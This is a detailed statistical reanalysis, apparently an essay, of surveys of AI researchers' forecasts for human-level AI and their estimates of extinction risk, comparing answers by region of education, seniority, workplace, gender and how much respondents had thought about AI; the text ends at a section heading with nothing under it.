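The regional difference has the same direction in all four surveys, under two definitions of human-level AI and both before and after the launch of ChatGPT. This is strong evidence that the difference exists among people who publish at NeurIPS and ICML. The four results are not independent, however, because every survey invited authors from these venues, some of whom probably answered more than once, and two members of the 2016 team also worked on the 2019 survey. Only a regional breakdown of the December 2024 answers can show whether the gap persisted.

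The 44-year and 11-year gaps have different comparison groups, so subtracting one from the other does not show that the regional gap closed by 33 years. The 44-year gap is between Asia and North America, which had much later forecasts than Europe in 2016. The 11-year gap is between Asia and everyone else, a group in which Europeans make up just over half.

In 2016 the whole sample's forecast reached 50% after 45 years and the Asian group's after 30. The Asian group made up 68 of the 211 people with a known region, so a rough calculation puts everyone else at about 52 years. Comparing the Asian group with everyone else, as in 2023, would have given a 2016 gap of about 22 years, half the well-known figure. The change of comparison group alone could therefore account for most of the apparent 33-year decline in the gap.

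The gap between respondents from Asia and the others may not have shrunk as a proportion of the expected wait. In 2016, respondents from Asia expected a wait 22 years shorter than the others' 52, or 42% less. In 2023, the estimated waits were 17 and 28 years, a difference of 39%. Both groups expected much shorter waits in 2023, so the same proportional difference would produce a smaller gap in years. The published figures are compatible with a constant proportional gap but cannot establish one, because the dates are approximate and the 2016 groups were small.

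The surveys also defined regions differently. In 2016 the team counted the Middle East separately from Asia and then grouped it under "other regions", whereas in the later surveys people educated there probably chose Asia. This probably had little effect, since people educated in the Middle East made up only 7% of respondents in 2016, according to the preprint of *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*, and their forecasts resembled those from Asia. The four venues added in 2023 probably made little difference either, since Grace and colleagues found that the HLMI dates of authors from the old and new venues differed by about three months.

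Only the 2016 and 2019 regressions allow a direct comparison of the size of the regional difference, because both measure Asia against North America on a logarithmic scale. The estimated difference fell from 1.05 in 2016 to 0.47 in 2019. The margin of error on that fall is about 0.61, slightly more than the fall itself, so the true difference could have shrunk a great deal or hardly at all. Some decline would be expected even if opinions had not changed, because results that attract attention for being unusually large tend to be smaller when measured again.

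## Comparing risk estimates by region and explaining the pattern

In the 2023 survey, respondents educated in Asia expected HLMI sooner than everyone else and gave slightly more weight to good outcomes. They also gave a median probability of extinction or disempowerment of 10%, twice the median for North America or Europe. A group more hopeful about AI would normally give a lower probability of catastrophe, so either the two results measure different things or one of them is less reliable than it appears.

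### The regional medians

Grace and colleagues report these medians by region of undergraduate education. The first five columns come from the question about HLMI's long-run effect, and the last comes from the extinction questions.

| Region | Extremely good | On balance good | Neutral | On balance bad | Extremely bad | Extinction or similar |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asia | 15% | 30% | 20% | 10% | 5% | 10% |
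| North America | 10% | 25% | 20% | 15% | 5% | 5% |
| Other location | 10% | 25% | 20% | 17.5% | 5% | 5% (Europe only) |

Regional differences in expected long-run effects are modest. Asia's median probability for an extremely good outcome is five points higher than North America's, which is half the drop in the median for all respondents between the 2019 survey (20%) and the 2023 survey (10%).

Medians cannot be added across categories, so the medians for the two good categories, which sum to 45% for Asia and 35% for North America, do not give the overall chance of a good outcome that respondents in each region see. Each respondent's five answers total 100%, but the medians total 80% for Asia and 75% for North America, because some people gave very high answers in one category, which raises its mean without moving its median. The three differences between Asia and North America are also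 not independent evidence, because anyone who assigns more probability to good outcomes has less left for bad ones.

Grace and colleagues give no margins of error or significance tests for any of these medians. Such figures can be sensitive to a single answer, as with the 17.5% in the last row. Few people would answer 17.5%, so it is most likely the midpoint between 15% and 20%, with half of the group answering 15% or less and the other half 20% or more. One additional answer could then have moved the median to 15%, the same as North America's, or to 20%.

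Grace and colleagues checked whether demographic characteristics were linked to views on HLMI, which is the closest thing to a test of the regional difference. They report that most characteristics had no statistically significant association with the answers. The two exceptions they name are region, which was associated with answers about when HLMI will arrive, and gender, which was associated with answers about its outcomes. Region apparently had no significant association with answers about outcomes. However, the check probably used the 369 respondents whose details the team looked up, and a five-point difference could easily go undetected in a sample of that size.

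### What the doubled extinction median implies

Because answers cluster at 5% and 10%, a small difference between the groups could explain the doubled median. The published totals can be used to calculate how small a difference would be enough.

For the Asian median to be 10%, at least half of the Asian group must have given 10% or more. About 46.5% of all respondents did so across the three extinction questions combined. If Asia supplied 39% of these answers, as it did for HLMI timing, then at most 44% of everyone else gave 10% or more, a gap of at least about six percentage points. The gap could be much larger, because the medians would be the same if 65% of the Asian group had given such answers.

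It is unclear whether chance could have produced a six-point gap, because Grace and colleagues do not specify whether the regional medians pool all three extinction questions. If they do, the comparison covers about 960 people from Asia and 1,500 from elsewhere, and chance would rarely produce a gap of more than four points. If the medians come only from the broad question, the groups are half as large, the smallest possible gap is about five points, and chance could account for it.

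This calculation compares Asia with all other regions combined, so it does not give a minimum gap between Asia and North America. If 50% of the Asian group and 49% of North Americans estimated the risk at 10% or more, and far fewer Europeans did, the medians would still be 10% for Asia and 5% for both North America and Europe.

An uneven mix of the three versions could not have caused the gap either. Even if the Asian group had received the loss-of-control version three percentage points more often than others, its share of answers at 10% or above would have risen by only about 0.2 points.

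### Why a hopeful group can give a higher extinction estimate

Part of the puzzle may come from comparing medians. Suppose respondents from Asia are six percentage points more likely than others to give at least 10% to the worst case on both types of question. The shares below are hypothetical but consistent with the published totals of 38% for the outcome question and 46.5% for the extinction questions.

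| Question | Asia: share giving at least 10% | Elsewhere: share giving at least 10% | Resulting medians |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extremely bad outcome, assuming HLMI | 42% | 36% | 5% and 5% |
| Extinction or similar | just over 50% | 44% | 10% and 5% |

The regions differ by the same amount on both questions, but the medians differ only on the second, where the Asian group crosses the halfway mark. The equal medians of 5% for an extremely bad outcome are therefore weak evidence that the regions agree about it. Respondents from Asia may be more worried about the worst case on both questions and also more hopeful about good outcomes.

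This combination is consistent. Someone could give 25% to an extremely good outcome, 30% to a good one, 25% to a neutral one and 10% to each of the two bad categories. That person would think good outcomes nearly three times as likely as bad ones and still give extinction-level outcomes a higher probability than the typical respondent does.

Only the outcome question assumes that HLMI arrives, so people who are more confident that it will arrive should also give a higher probability of extinction, even if they think HLMI is no more dangerous. This could raise the Asian figure a little, but it could not double the underlying probability. Respondents outside Asia give HLMI a 50% chance of arriving within about 28 years, so on average they must give it a more than 50% chance of arriving within a century. Even if everyone in the Asian group were certain that HLMI would arrive within a century,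 their probability would be less than twice as high.

Differences in who answered each question are a less likely cause, since at least 2,563 of the 2,778 respondents answered one question of each kind. If the regional extinction medians pool all three versions of the question, they come from almost the same people as the outcome medians. If they come from only one version, they reflect a random subset of those people, and chance affects the result more.

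A second large survey shows how much the impression of researchers' views depends on the question asked. A team at University College London surveyed 4,260 AI researchers worldwide in the summer of 2024 to find out whether public discussion of AI represented researchers' opinions (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026, *What are AI researchers worried about?*). According to Tech Brew's *AI researchers are split on how AI will impact society*, 54% thought AI had more benefits than risks, 33% thought the two were about equal, and 9% thought the risks were greater. The most common concerns were misinformation (77%) and the use of personal data without consent (65%).

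Karanam, a member of the UCL team, concludes in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* that the survey suggests they are not. In AI Impacts' survey, nearly half of respondents gave extinction or something similar a probability of at least 10%. The two surveys asked different questions, and their samples may also differ. A researcher or regional group that worries most about misinformation and thinks AI will do more good than harm could still answer 10% when asked directly about extinction.

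### What an explanation has to account for

A good explanation of the regional pattern would account for earlier HLMI dates, more weight on good outcomes and, if the difference is real, a higher probability of extinction. These may have different causes. A characteristic such as seniority can explain a regional gap only if it is more common in one region and people who have it answer differently.

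| Possible explanation | What it predicts | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Public optimism about technology in Asia | More weight on good outcomes and less on all bad ones | Conjecture, and a poor fit for the extinction medians |
| Less exposure to the AI safety debate in Asia | A smaller gap between people who know equally well what AI safety is about | Tested for timelines, not for risk |
| Career stage | A smaller gap between people of equal seniority | Tested for timelines, not for risk |
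| Research area | A smaller gap between people in the same area | Conjecture |
| Migration | Different answers from those who left Asia and those who stayed | Conjecture |
| Different readings of the definitions | A gap that changes with the wording | Partly tested for timelines, not for risk |

### Public attitudes to technology

Researchers may absorb the attitudes of the society they grew up in. If people in Asia are generally more positive about AI, researchers educated there might expect it to arrive sooner and do more good.

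The idea that China is more favorable to AI than Western countries is common enough for researchers to use it as a starting hypothesis. *Cultural Dimensions of AI Perception* (2024) tests whether Germans are more critical of AI than Chinese people, using an online questionnaire in which members of the public in both countries judged short scenarios of imaginary futures. This is only indirect evidence about researchers in Asia and North America, because the study covers the public in two countries, one of them European, and people who publish at NeurIPS are an unusual group in any country.

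A second hypothesis in the same study predicts that people who see more benefit in an application of AI see less risk in it. If this also held across regions, researchers from regions with a more optimistic public would give higher probabilities to good outcomes and lower ones to extinction. The Asian group did give higher probabilities to good outcomes, but it did not give lower ones to extinction.

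Some evidence suggests that researchers who expect advanced AI also tend to be optimistic about it. In the UCL survey, 51% agreed that AI research will inevitably lead to artificial general intelligence, meaning a system at least as good as people at most tasks, and 24% disagreed. Tech Brew reports that those who agreed were more likely to favor fast development and to see more benefits than risks. This resembles the pattern in the Asian group, which predicted early dates and hopeful outcomes. But the UCL question gave no timescale, so someone who agreed could still think human-level AI is a century away.

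The 2019 survey by Zhang and colleagues comes closer to testing whether optimism about outcomes explains the regional gap in timelines. In the survey's fullest model, respondents' views of AI's long-run impact had no clear relationship with their timelines, and including those views did not remove the gap. So such optimism probably does not explain the earlier dates, although a broader enthusiasm for technology, which the survey did not measure, could still contribute.

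### Exposure to the AI safety debate

Much of the early public debate about whether AI could cause human extinction took place in English, among researchers and organizations in North America and Britain, so researchers educated in Asia may have come across less of it.

The membership of expert panels gives a rough indication of how familiar researchers in each region are with AI safety. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) is a Delphi study, in which a panel of experts gives judgements over several rounds. Nearly all of its 272 experts had worked on AI risk for at least two years. Of the 211 whose region the study gives, 91 were from North America, 76 from Europe and 17 (8%) from Asia. By comparison, 39% of the HLMI answers in the 2023 survey came from Asia. Some of this difference may come from how the team found its experts, so it does not establish how much a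 typical researcher in Asia knows about AI safety.

For timelines, the 2019 survey offers a more direct test. The regional gap was about the same whether or not the model included familiarity with AI safety, so low familiarity in Asia cannot have contributed much to the early dates predicted there. However, self-ratings are an imperfect measure of exposure, and some respondents' ratings were missing.

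The extinction medians are harder to reconcile with this explanation. If exposure to arguments about AI risk makes people more worried, the less exposed researchers in Asia should give lower probabilities of extinction, but their median is higher.

Exposure could still explain the pattern if it lowers many researchers' risk estimates. In such a heated debate, people hear rebuttals as well as warnings, and some may grow tired of both. Grace and colleagues asked 671 respondents to what extent people's concerns about future AI risks come from misunderstandings of AI research, and 55% answered "to a large extent" or "almost entirely". If that view were more common in North America than in Asia, it could help explain the lower North American median. They do not break the answers down by region, so this remains a guess.

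### Career stage and research area

The Asian group may contain more doctoral students, or more people from a fast-moving area such as language models. If so, a difference between students and professors, or between fields, would look like a difference between continents.

The 2016 and 2019 regressions tested the first possibility for timelines. Both controlled for measures of seniority and the regional gap remained, so differences in career stage could not explain much of it.

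The 2023 article does not include an analysis of this kind, but simple arithmetic supports the same conclusion. Suppose junior researchers make up 70% of the Asian group and 50% of everyone else. For that 20-point difference to produce the whole 11-year gap, junior researchers would need to expect HLMI about 55 years sooner than senior ones (11 / 0.2). The sample as a whole gave HLMI an even chance of arriving within 24 years. Grace and colleagues found no significant effect when they compared small groups by citations and time in field, and a 55-year difference would have been hard to miss even in groups that small.

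The same arithmetic applies to research area, but there is little evidence about the size of the effect. The survey asked some respondents which area they had worked in longest, but the published results do not compare HLMI dates between areas. Conference venue is a weak substitute for research area. Respondents from the four venues added in 2023 gave nearly the same HLMI dates as those from NeurIPS and ICML, which is evidence against a large effect only to the extent that the venues attract different kinds of work.

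Nobody has published a regional comparison of answers on extinction and long-run outcomes that holds career stage or research area constant. Relative to the spread of answers, these regional differences are smaller than the timeline gap, so a modest difference in the groups' composition would matter more. If 50% of the Asian group gave at least 10% on the extinction questions, lowering that share by one percentage point would bring the group's median down to 5%.

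### Migration

Because the regional groups take no account of where people went after their first degree, migration could affect the comparison in two ways.

Someone who moves from India to the United States to work on AI may be unusually convinced that the technology will matter, which could lead them to predict earlier dates and give larger estimates of both benefit and harm. If so, emigrants would give more extreme answers than people who studied in the same country and stayed.

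Alternatively, researchers may gradually come to share their colleagues' views. Emigrants from Asia would then hold views similar to those of North Americans, and the published gap would understate the difference between people who work in the two regions. For example, if half of the Asian group had moved abroad and fully adopted their new colleagues' views, an 11-year gap for the whole group would imply a gap of about 22 years for those who stayed.

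Comparing people educated in Asia who now work there with those who work in North America would help to distinguish these possibilities, but Grace and colleagues do not report this comparison. A survey of scholars working in China would not settle the matter by itself, because it would leave out emigrants and include people who had studied abroad and returned. It would be useful only if it recorded where respondents had studied and used the same questions as AI Impacts.

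### How respondents read the questions

Someone who reads "every task" in the definition of HLMI as "nearly every task that matters" will give an earlier date. If this looser reading is more common among people educated in Asia, the regional difference could come from how respondents read the definition rather than how fast they expect progress to be.

If the gap arose because some respondents misread a phrase in the HLMI question as setting a looser standard, it should shrink when a survey sets a less demanding standard, since there is less room to loosen it. The 2019 survey set such a standard, and its estimated gap was smaller than the one in 2016, though not clearly so. But the gap did not disappear, and in 2016 it also appeared in the dates for automating all occupations, a milestone with a separate definition. That misreading therefore cannot be the whole explanation.

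Language alone would not explain this regional pattern. English is a second language for many researchers educated in Asia, who may have read the questions differently as a result, but it is also a second language for most of those educated in Europe. The European group gave much later dates than the Asian group in 2016 and had the same median estimate of extinction risk as North Americans in 2023.

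The wording of the extinction questions could matter more. They cover "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment", whereas the worst category of the outcome question gives only extinction as its example. A respondent who expected machines to take over most important decisions, and to make them well, might count that as disempowerment but not as an extremely bad outcome. If this view were more common in Asia, it would explain why respondents there had a higher median extinction estimate but gave more hopeful answers about HLMI. There is no direct evidence for this explanation yet, but a future survey could test it by asking about extinction and disempowerment separately. If the explanation is right, the regional gap should be wider for disempowerment.

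## Judging reports of little difference by seniority and workplace

Seniority and workplace appear to have mattered less than region in the 2023 survey. Grace and colleagues found no significant effect of citations or time in field on predicted HLMI dates, "little effect" of seniority on expectations of an extremely bad outcome, and the same median extinction estimate in academia and industry. These results can mean that the groups hold similar views or that too few people answered for a difference to show, and the group sizes help distinguish between the two.

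### HLMI dates by citations and time in field

Grace and colleagues split respondents into quarters by citation count, and again by time in field, and plotted an average HLMI curve for each quarter. The citation quarters contain 53, 56, 63 and 57 people, and the time-in-field quarters contain 65, 36, 48 and 59. The time-in-field quarters are probably uneven because people answered in whole years and many gave the same number. The captions state that neither characteristic had a significant effect, but they don't give dates or margins of error, or name the test.

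Statistical power is the probability that a test detects a difference of a given size when that difference exists. Researchers often aim for 80%. Power depends on how much individual answers vary, and Grace and colleagues do not publish how much HLMI dates vary within each group. The calculation below therefore assumes that, within a group, the natural logarithm of the number of years people expect to wait has a standard deviation of 1. About two thirds of the group would then give a wait between 0.37 and 2.7 times the typical one.

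For two groups of 55 people, the calculation has three steps:

1. The standard error of the difference between the groups' average logarithms is √(1/55 + 1/55), or 0.19.
2. To reach 80% power at the usual 5% significance level, the true difference has to be about 2.8 standard errors. A result needs 1.96 to count as significant, and the other 0.84 keeps it above that line in four samples out of five. Multiplying 2.8 by 0.19 gives 0.53.
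3. Raising *e* to the power of 0.53 turns the difference in logarithms into a ratio of 1.7.

One group's typical wait would therefore have to be about 1.7 times the other's. The table applies the same formula to the actual groups. The last column converts each ratio to years, assuming the two groups lie on either side of the overall 24-year wait.

| Groups compared | People in each | Ratio detectable with 80% power | Example |
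|---|---|---|---|
| First and fourth citation quarters | 53 and 57 | 1.7 | 18 and 31 years |
| First and fourth time-in-field quarters | 65 and 59 | 1.7 | 19 and 31 years |
| Second and third time-in-field quarters | 36 and 48 | 1.9 | 18 and 33 years |
| Asia and North America | 624 and 414 | 1.2 | 22 and 26 years |

The regional comparison could detect a gap of about four years, while the seniority comparisons could detect only gaps of 12 years or more. The estimated wait was about 17 years for people educated in Asia and about 28 for those educated elsewhere. If the most and least cited researchers differed by as much, a comparison of two citation quarters would miss the difference about one time in four. If one group's wait were only 1.3 times the other's, the comparison would miss the difference nearly three times in four.

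A test for a steady trend across all four quarters would use everyone's answers, but it would be only slightly more sensitive, detecting a ratio of about 1.6 between the top and bottom quarters.

The assumed standard deviation is probably not too high, since the 2016 regression implied a value of about 1.1. If the true value were 1.5, the detectable ratios would rise to 2.2 for groups of 55 and 1.3 for the regional groups. "Never" answers could make differences even harder to detect. If the test averaged logarithms, a single person whose 50% date was "never" (recorded as 100 million years) would lengthen the typical wait in a group of 55 by about a third. A sensible test would trim such answers or use only their rank.

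To show that two groups are similar, researchers need more than a non-significant result. They have to decide which differences are too small to matter, then check that the margin of error excludes anything larger. Suppose they would ignore a difference if one group's wait was less than 20% longer than the other's. Even if two groups of 55 gave the same typical date, the 95% interval would allow one group's wait to be 45% longer, so groups of this size could never establish similarity by that standard. With groups as large as the Asian and North American ones, the same result would limit the difference to 13%.

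Detecting a ratio of 1.2 with 80% power would require about 470 people in each quarter. The total would be nearly 1,900, more than the 1,714 who answered the HLMI question.

The 2023 result is therefore weak evidence by itself, but the 2016 and 2019 regressions also found no clear relationship between forecasts and either citations or career length. Three surveys would probably have detected a very large effect, such as junior researchers expecting to wait half as long as senior ones, but all three could have missed a difference of 20% or 30%.

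### Seniority and an extremely bad outcome

Grace and colleagues report that 57.8% of all participants gave at least a 5% probability to HLMI having an extremely bad long-run outcome.

| Measure of seniority | Broadest group | Middle group | Most senior group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Citations | 100 or more: 62.3% | 1,000 or more: 59.0% | 10,000 or more: 56.3% |
| Year PhD began | By 2018: 58.8% | By 2013: 58.5% | By 2003: 54.7% |
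| Years in current field | 5 or more: 54.4% | 10 or more: 51.4% | 20 or more: 48.0% |

These groups are nested, so everyone with 20 years in a field also counts among those with at least 10 and at least 5. Neighboring figures in a row therefore cover some of the same people, and comparing them makes the difference look smaller than it is.

Separating the groups requires their sizes, which Grace and colleagues do not publish. They do report that the median respondent had worked in their area for five years, so at least half of those asked had five years or more. Suppose that exactly half did, that a quarter had at least 10 years, and that one in twelve had at least 20. If the people asked about their experience resembled the whole sample, the separate groups would have given these answers:

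| Years in current field | Assumed share of people | Share giving at least 5% to an extremely bad outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Under 5 | 50% | 61% |
| 5 to 9 | 25% | 57% |
| 10 to 19 | 17% | 53% |
| 20 or more | 8% | 48% |

For example, the figure for people with 5 to 9 years comes from removing the more experienced half from the group with five years or more: 2 × 54.4 − 51.4 = 57.4. The published row falls by only 6.4 percentage points, but the separate groups differ by about 13 points.

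"Little effect" is a poor description of a 13-point difference. Even in the published figures, the share among people with 20 years in their field is almost 10 points below the share for all participants. Fewer than half of that group gave 5% or more, so its median must be below the survey's well-known figure of 5%.

The decline could still be chance. About 12% of the HLMI timing answers came with a time in field. If the same proportion holds for the outcome question, roughly 330 people gave both answers. With the group sizes assumed above, a trend at least this strong would appear about one time in eight even if experience had no effect. The most experienced group may have as few as 25 people, the smallest number that can produce a share of 48.0% (12 out of 25), and one changed answer could then raise the share to 52%. The results are compatible with both no effect and a substantial one,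 so "no clear effect" would be more accurate.

The other two measures, PhD date and citations, give less reason to suspect a decline. The share is nearly the same for people who started their PhD by 2018 and by 2013, and about four points lower for those who started by 2003. Compared with all participants, the share is higher in the broadest citation group and slightly lower in the most cited group. If the citation counts come from the 369 people whose details the team looked up, that sample's average could differ from the full sample's by as much as five points, so a small gap between a citation group and all participants is weak evidence of a real difference.

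In all three rows the most senior group gave the lowest figure, but the rows for citations and PhD dates probably describe the same 369 people. Time in field may also reflect which branch of AI people work in. Those who have spent 20 years in one area may work in older branches, where recent progress has felt less dramatic, while an equally senior colleague who moved to language models would have fewer years in their current field. No published analysis separates the effect of seniority from that of branch.

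Grace and colleagues included these figures to answer the narrower question of whether the lower participation they had found among highly cited authors distorted the overall result. For that purpose, "little effect" is a fair description. If people with 20 years in their field were a twelfth of respondents and had responded at 69% of the average rate (the figure for authors with at least 1,000 citations), correcting for this would lower the overall 57.8% by only about 0.4 points.

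Grace and colleagues cite a 2023 Generation Lab poll of 216 computer science professors, which gives a rough check on senior academics. In that poll, 72% were somewhat or extremely optimistic about where "we will land with AI in the end", and 17% were pessimistic. In AI Impacts' survey, 68% of all respondents thought good outcomes from HLMI more likely than bad ones. The questions differ too much for a close comparison, but the professors do not seem gloomier than AI Impacts' respondents, or much more hopeful. The poll does not show how many of the optimists also saw a 5% chance of catastrophe, as nearly half of the optimists in AI Impacts' survey did.

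### Academia and industry

The median answers from people in industry were slightly more hopeful than those from academics.

| Outcome | Industry | Academia |
|---|---|---|
| Extremely good | 12.75% | 10% |
| On balance good | 30% | 25% |
| Neutral | 20% | 20% |
| On balance bad | 15% | 15% |
| Extremely bad | 5% | 5% |
| Extinction or similar (separate question) | 5% | 5% |

Both differences are small and could easily have been different. The industry median of 12.75%, like the regional median of 17.5%, is probably the midpoint between two answers, such as 10% and 15.5%. A handful of different answers could therefore have lowered it to the academic median or raised it to about 15%. The gap for "on balance good" is one step on a scale where most people answer in multiples of five.

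For the two good categories, the medians for people in industry were also within a few points of those for people educated in Asia. If industry employs a larger share of people educated in Asia than of other respondents, the workplace difference could partly reflect region, or the regional difference could partly reflect workplace. Grace and colleagues do not break the answers down by workplace and region together.

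The equal medians for extinction are compatible with a real difference between industry and academia. Across the three extinction questions combined, about 46.5% of respondents gave at least 10%. For both medians to be 5%, fewer than half of each group can have given such an answer. If a quarter of respondents worked in industry and the rest in academia, the shares could have been 36% in industry and almost 50% in academia, or almost 50% in industry and just over 45% in academia. People in industry could therefore have been up to 14 points less likely than academics to give at least 10%, or nearly 5 points more likely, without any change in either median.

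The industry and academia groups are probably large enough for a useful test, unlike the seniority quarters. In the preprint of the survey, Grace and colleagues report standard deviations between 22 and 26 percentage points for the extinction answers. With the same assumed split, about 660 people in industry and 1,980 in academia answered one of the three questions. A comparison of their means would have 80% power to detect a gap of about three percentage points, where the overall mean is about 17%. Finding no difference in such a test would be good evidence that the two groups broadly agree, which the published medians cannot provide however many people answered.

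This matters for an argument in the AI Impacts FAQ. Grace suggests that people in industry were probably more likely than academics to recognize the survey team, so if recognition had attracted worried respondents, industry should have given higher estimates of risk. She notes that both groups gave medians of at least 5%. This supports her main conclusion that recognition does not account for the headline figure, since that conclusion only requires each group's median to reach 5%. But recognition could still have had some influence, because the share of respondents giving 10% or more could shift by several points without changing either median.

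There is no published HLMI date for either workplace. The team checked workplace, among other characteristics, in the sample of 369, and it seems to have had no significant association with the answers. In the 2019 regression, the coefficient for working in academia was 0.176, which means that academics expected to wait 19% longer than others with the same characteristics, but the 95% interval runs from 16% less to 69% more. Academics could have noticeably later timelines than people in industry, and a survey of that size might not detect the difference.

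### Women's less extreme expectations

Grace and colleagues checked whether views on HLMI varied with demographic characteristics, including citations, workplace, region and gender. They named only gender as linked to the outcomes respondents expected from HLMI. Women "generally expected less extreme positive or negative outcomes", giving less probability to both ends of the scale and more to the middle. A comparison of optimism alone could miss this difference, because the lower probabilities of extremely good and extremely bad outcomes would partly cancel out.

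The size of the difference is unpublished. If the result comes from the sample of 369, it compares roughly 37 women with 332 men. With groups of that size, a difference is significant only if it is at least a third of a standard deviation in the sample. A smaller true difference would reach that threshold only if chance exaggerated it, so the true difference is probably smaller than the one in the sample. The team also checked several characteristics, which makes it more likely that at least one would appear significant by chance.

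A larger sample would settle the matter, since women probably gave more than 250 of the 2,704 outcome answers. To get one, the team would have to ask for every respondent's gender or look it up.

### Language-processing researchers in 2022

For comparison, *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?* (Michael, Holtzman and colleagues, 2022) asked people who work on natural-language processing (NLP), the branch of AI concerned with human language, about disputes in their field. The survey ran in May and June 2022, shortly before the launch of ChatGPT. Grace and colleagues report that 327 people took part, about 5% of the target population of 6,323. Among the participants, 36% agreed that decisions made by AI could plausibly cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as all-out nuclear war, and 64% disagreed.

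The 36% is close to the 38% of respondents in the 2023 survey who gave at least a 10% chance to an extremely bad outcome, but the match may be a coincidence. "Plausible" does not correspond to any particular probability, so someone who puts the risk at 2% might agree with the statement or reject it. A nuclear war could also fall well short of extinction, which should make agreement easier, while the limit to this century should make it harder.

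The NLP survey is also too small to reveal much about differences by seniority or workplace. If its 327 respondents fell into four equal groups by career stage, two of those groups would have to differ by about 21 percentage points on the catastrophe question for a comparison to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. A comparison would usually miss even a 13-point difference, the estimate given above for time in field.

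Its most useful result for judging group differences is that researchers can badly misjudge what their colleagues believe. When Michael and colleagues asked respondents to predict the survey's results, they greatly overestimated how many in the community thought that larger models could solve real-world problems, and underestimated how many valued linguistic theory and work with other disciplines. Asking people in industry or senior academics for their views is therefore more reliable than relying on the first group's reputation for enthusiasm or the second's for skepticism.

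### The Forecasting Research Institute's panel

The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict events, has surveyed a panel of experts every month since June 2025. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) describes this panel, known as LEAP, which includes computer scientists, people in the AI industry, economists and policy researchers, along with members of the public and "superforecasters", who have done unusually well in earlier forecasting competitions.

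The expert groups are nearly as small as the seniority quarters. Respondents to LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025), which covered AI in science and medicine, included 63 computer scientists, 57 people from industry, 60 economists and 97 policy researchers. With about 60 people in each of two groups, a single question has 80% power only for gaps of at least half a standard deviation.

However, the Institute made many such comparisons. Over the first three waves, it compared every pair of expert groups on each forecast where one direction clearly meant faster AI progress. It found a significant difference in 32 of the 408 comparisons (7.8%) and concluded that this was similar to what chance would produce. At a 5% threshold, chance alone would produce about 20.

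Together, the 408 results are evidence that the groups are similar, which a single non-significant comparison between groups of this size would not be. If every pair of groups truly differed by 0.3 standard deviations on every forecast, a test with 60 people in each group would detect the difference about 37% of the time, so about 150 comparisons should have been significant. If the true difference were 0.1 standard deviations, the expected number would be about 35, close to the actual 32. The results therefore fit small differences or none, but not moderate differences on every forecast.

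There are far fewer than 408 independent tests, because the same people answered many questions and each group appears in several pairs. If the 57 people from industry were unusually cautious for their sector, that would affect all their results. A difference confined to a few questions could also go unnoticed among the rest.

The Institute thought the result challenged the common belief that employees of AI companies expect faster progress than other experts. But only 20 of the panel's 76 industry experts worked at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta or Nvidia, so the result reflects the views of industry in general more than those of the leading companies. The result also doesn't test the effect of prominence, because the Institute chose its experts partly for their standing. More than half of the 76 computer scientists were professors, mostly at top-ranked institutions, whereas AI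 Impacts invited both doctoral students and professors.

The forecasts in those waves were mainly about the near future, such as AI's use at work, electricity consumption and role in drug discovery. Researchers in different sectors could agree about these and still disagree about extinction. A small panel can also establish little about extinction risk. According to Grace and colleagues, Karger and co-authors held an earlier tournament in 2022, asking experts and superforecasters for the probability that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. The AI experts' median was 3%, with a 95% interval from 0.49% to 10%. That interval includes both the 5% median for people educated in North America and Europe and the 10% median for those educated in Asia.

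LEAP members gave timelines for artificial general intelligence in the eighth wave, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*. Comparing those answers by sector would come closer to the HLMI question than the 2025 results do, but with groups of about 60, the comparison could reliably detect only large differences.

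## Comparing respondents by how much they had thought about AI's impacts

Respondents to the 2023 survey who had thought a lot about advanced AI gave a median probability of 9% to human extinction or similar disempowerment, compared with 5% among those who had thought little about it. In the article that reports these medians, 71% of the first group and 34% of the second gave an extremely bad outcome more than a 10% chance, which makes the difference look much larger. Those percentages conflict with other published results, so the size of the difference is uncertain. Its cause is also unclear, because researchers may start to worry about AI after thinking about it, or think about it because they already worry.

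### What the two ratings measure

Few respondents chose the top rating, "a great deal", for how much they had thought about either subject. Grace and colleagues report that 7.6% did so for HLMI's timing and 10.3% for the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines.

A person may have thought about dates but not consequences, or the reverse. Neither question mentions risk, so a researcher who has spent years studying how AI could speed up drug discovery could truthfully report having thought a great deal about social impacts. But Grace and colleagues describe people with high ratings as having thought more "about AI risks", which is narrower than the survey's wording.

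The ratings also don't measure knowledge. Respondents had no common standard for "a lot", so one person might use it for a few long conversations and another only for years of reading. They also rated themselves after answering the questions about extinction. Someone who had just given a probability of 30% may have remembered past worries more easily than someone who had given zero, and so chosen a higher rating.

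For the question about HLMI's long-run outcome, Grace and colleagues compare 1,113 people who had thought "a lot" or "a great deal" about social impacts with 621 who had thought "very little" or "a little". The first group is 41% of the 2,704 people who answered, and the second is 23%. The other 970 chose the middle option or did not rate themselves. Only about 280 respondents chose "a great deal", so roughly three quarters of the first group must have chosen "a lot". Most of the group are therefore probably ordinary AI researchers with some interest in the subject, not specialists in AI safety.

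### The medians

The table shows the median answers of the two groups. The last column comes from the extinction questions.

| Group | Extremely good | On balance good | Neutral | On balance bad | Extremely bad | Extinction or similar |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thought more | 15% | 25% | 20% | 15% | 5% | 9% |
| Thought less | 10% | 30% | 20% | 12% | 5% | 5% |

Grace and colleagues do not say which of the two ratings they used for these medians. For the extinction questions, they probably used the one about social impacts, because Grace links the 5% to that rating in AI Impacts' FAQ.

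Few people answer exactly 9%, so a median of 9% means that almost half of those who had thought more about AI's impacts gave at least 10%. Across the three extinction questions combined, about 46.5% of all respondents gave at least 10%. If those who had thought more supplied 41% of all answers to these questions, then about 44% of everyone else gave at least 10%, which is about six percentage points lower than among those who had thought more.

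The gap between the two groups in the table could be wider, because "everyone else" includes the people in the middle. If the middle group's share lies between the other two, between 35% and 44% of those who had thought less gave at least 10%, which makes the gap 6 to 15 points. With groups of this size, chance would rarely produce a gap of more than five points if the medians pool all three questions, or more than seven if they come from the broad question alone. The difference is probably real, but it may be small.

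On the outcome question, respondents who had thought more about AI's impacts gave a higher median probability to extremely good outcomes and the same median probability to extremely bad ones. They gave less to moderately good outcomes and slightly more to moderately bad ones. If the medians are right, these respondents may expect AI to have larger effects, whether very good or catastrophic, rather than simply being more pessimistic.

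### Percentages that conflict with the medians

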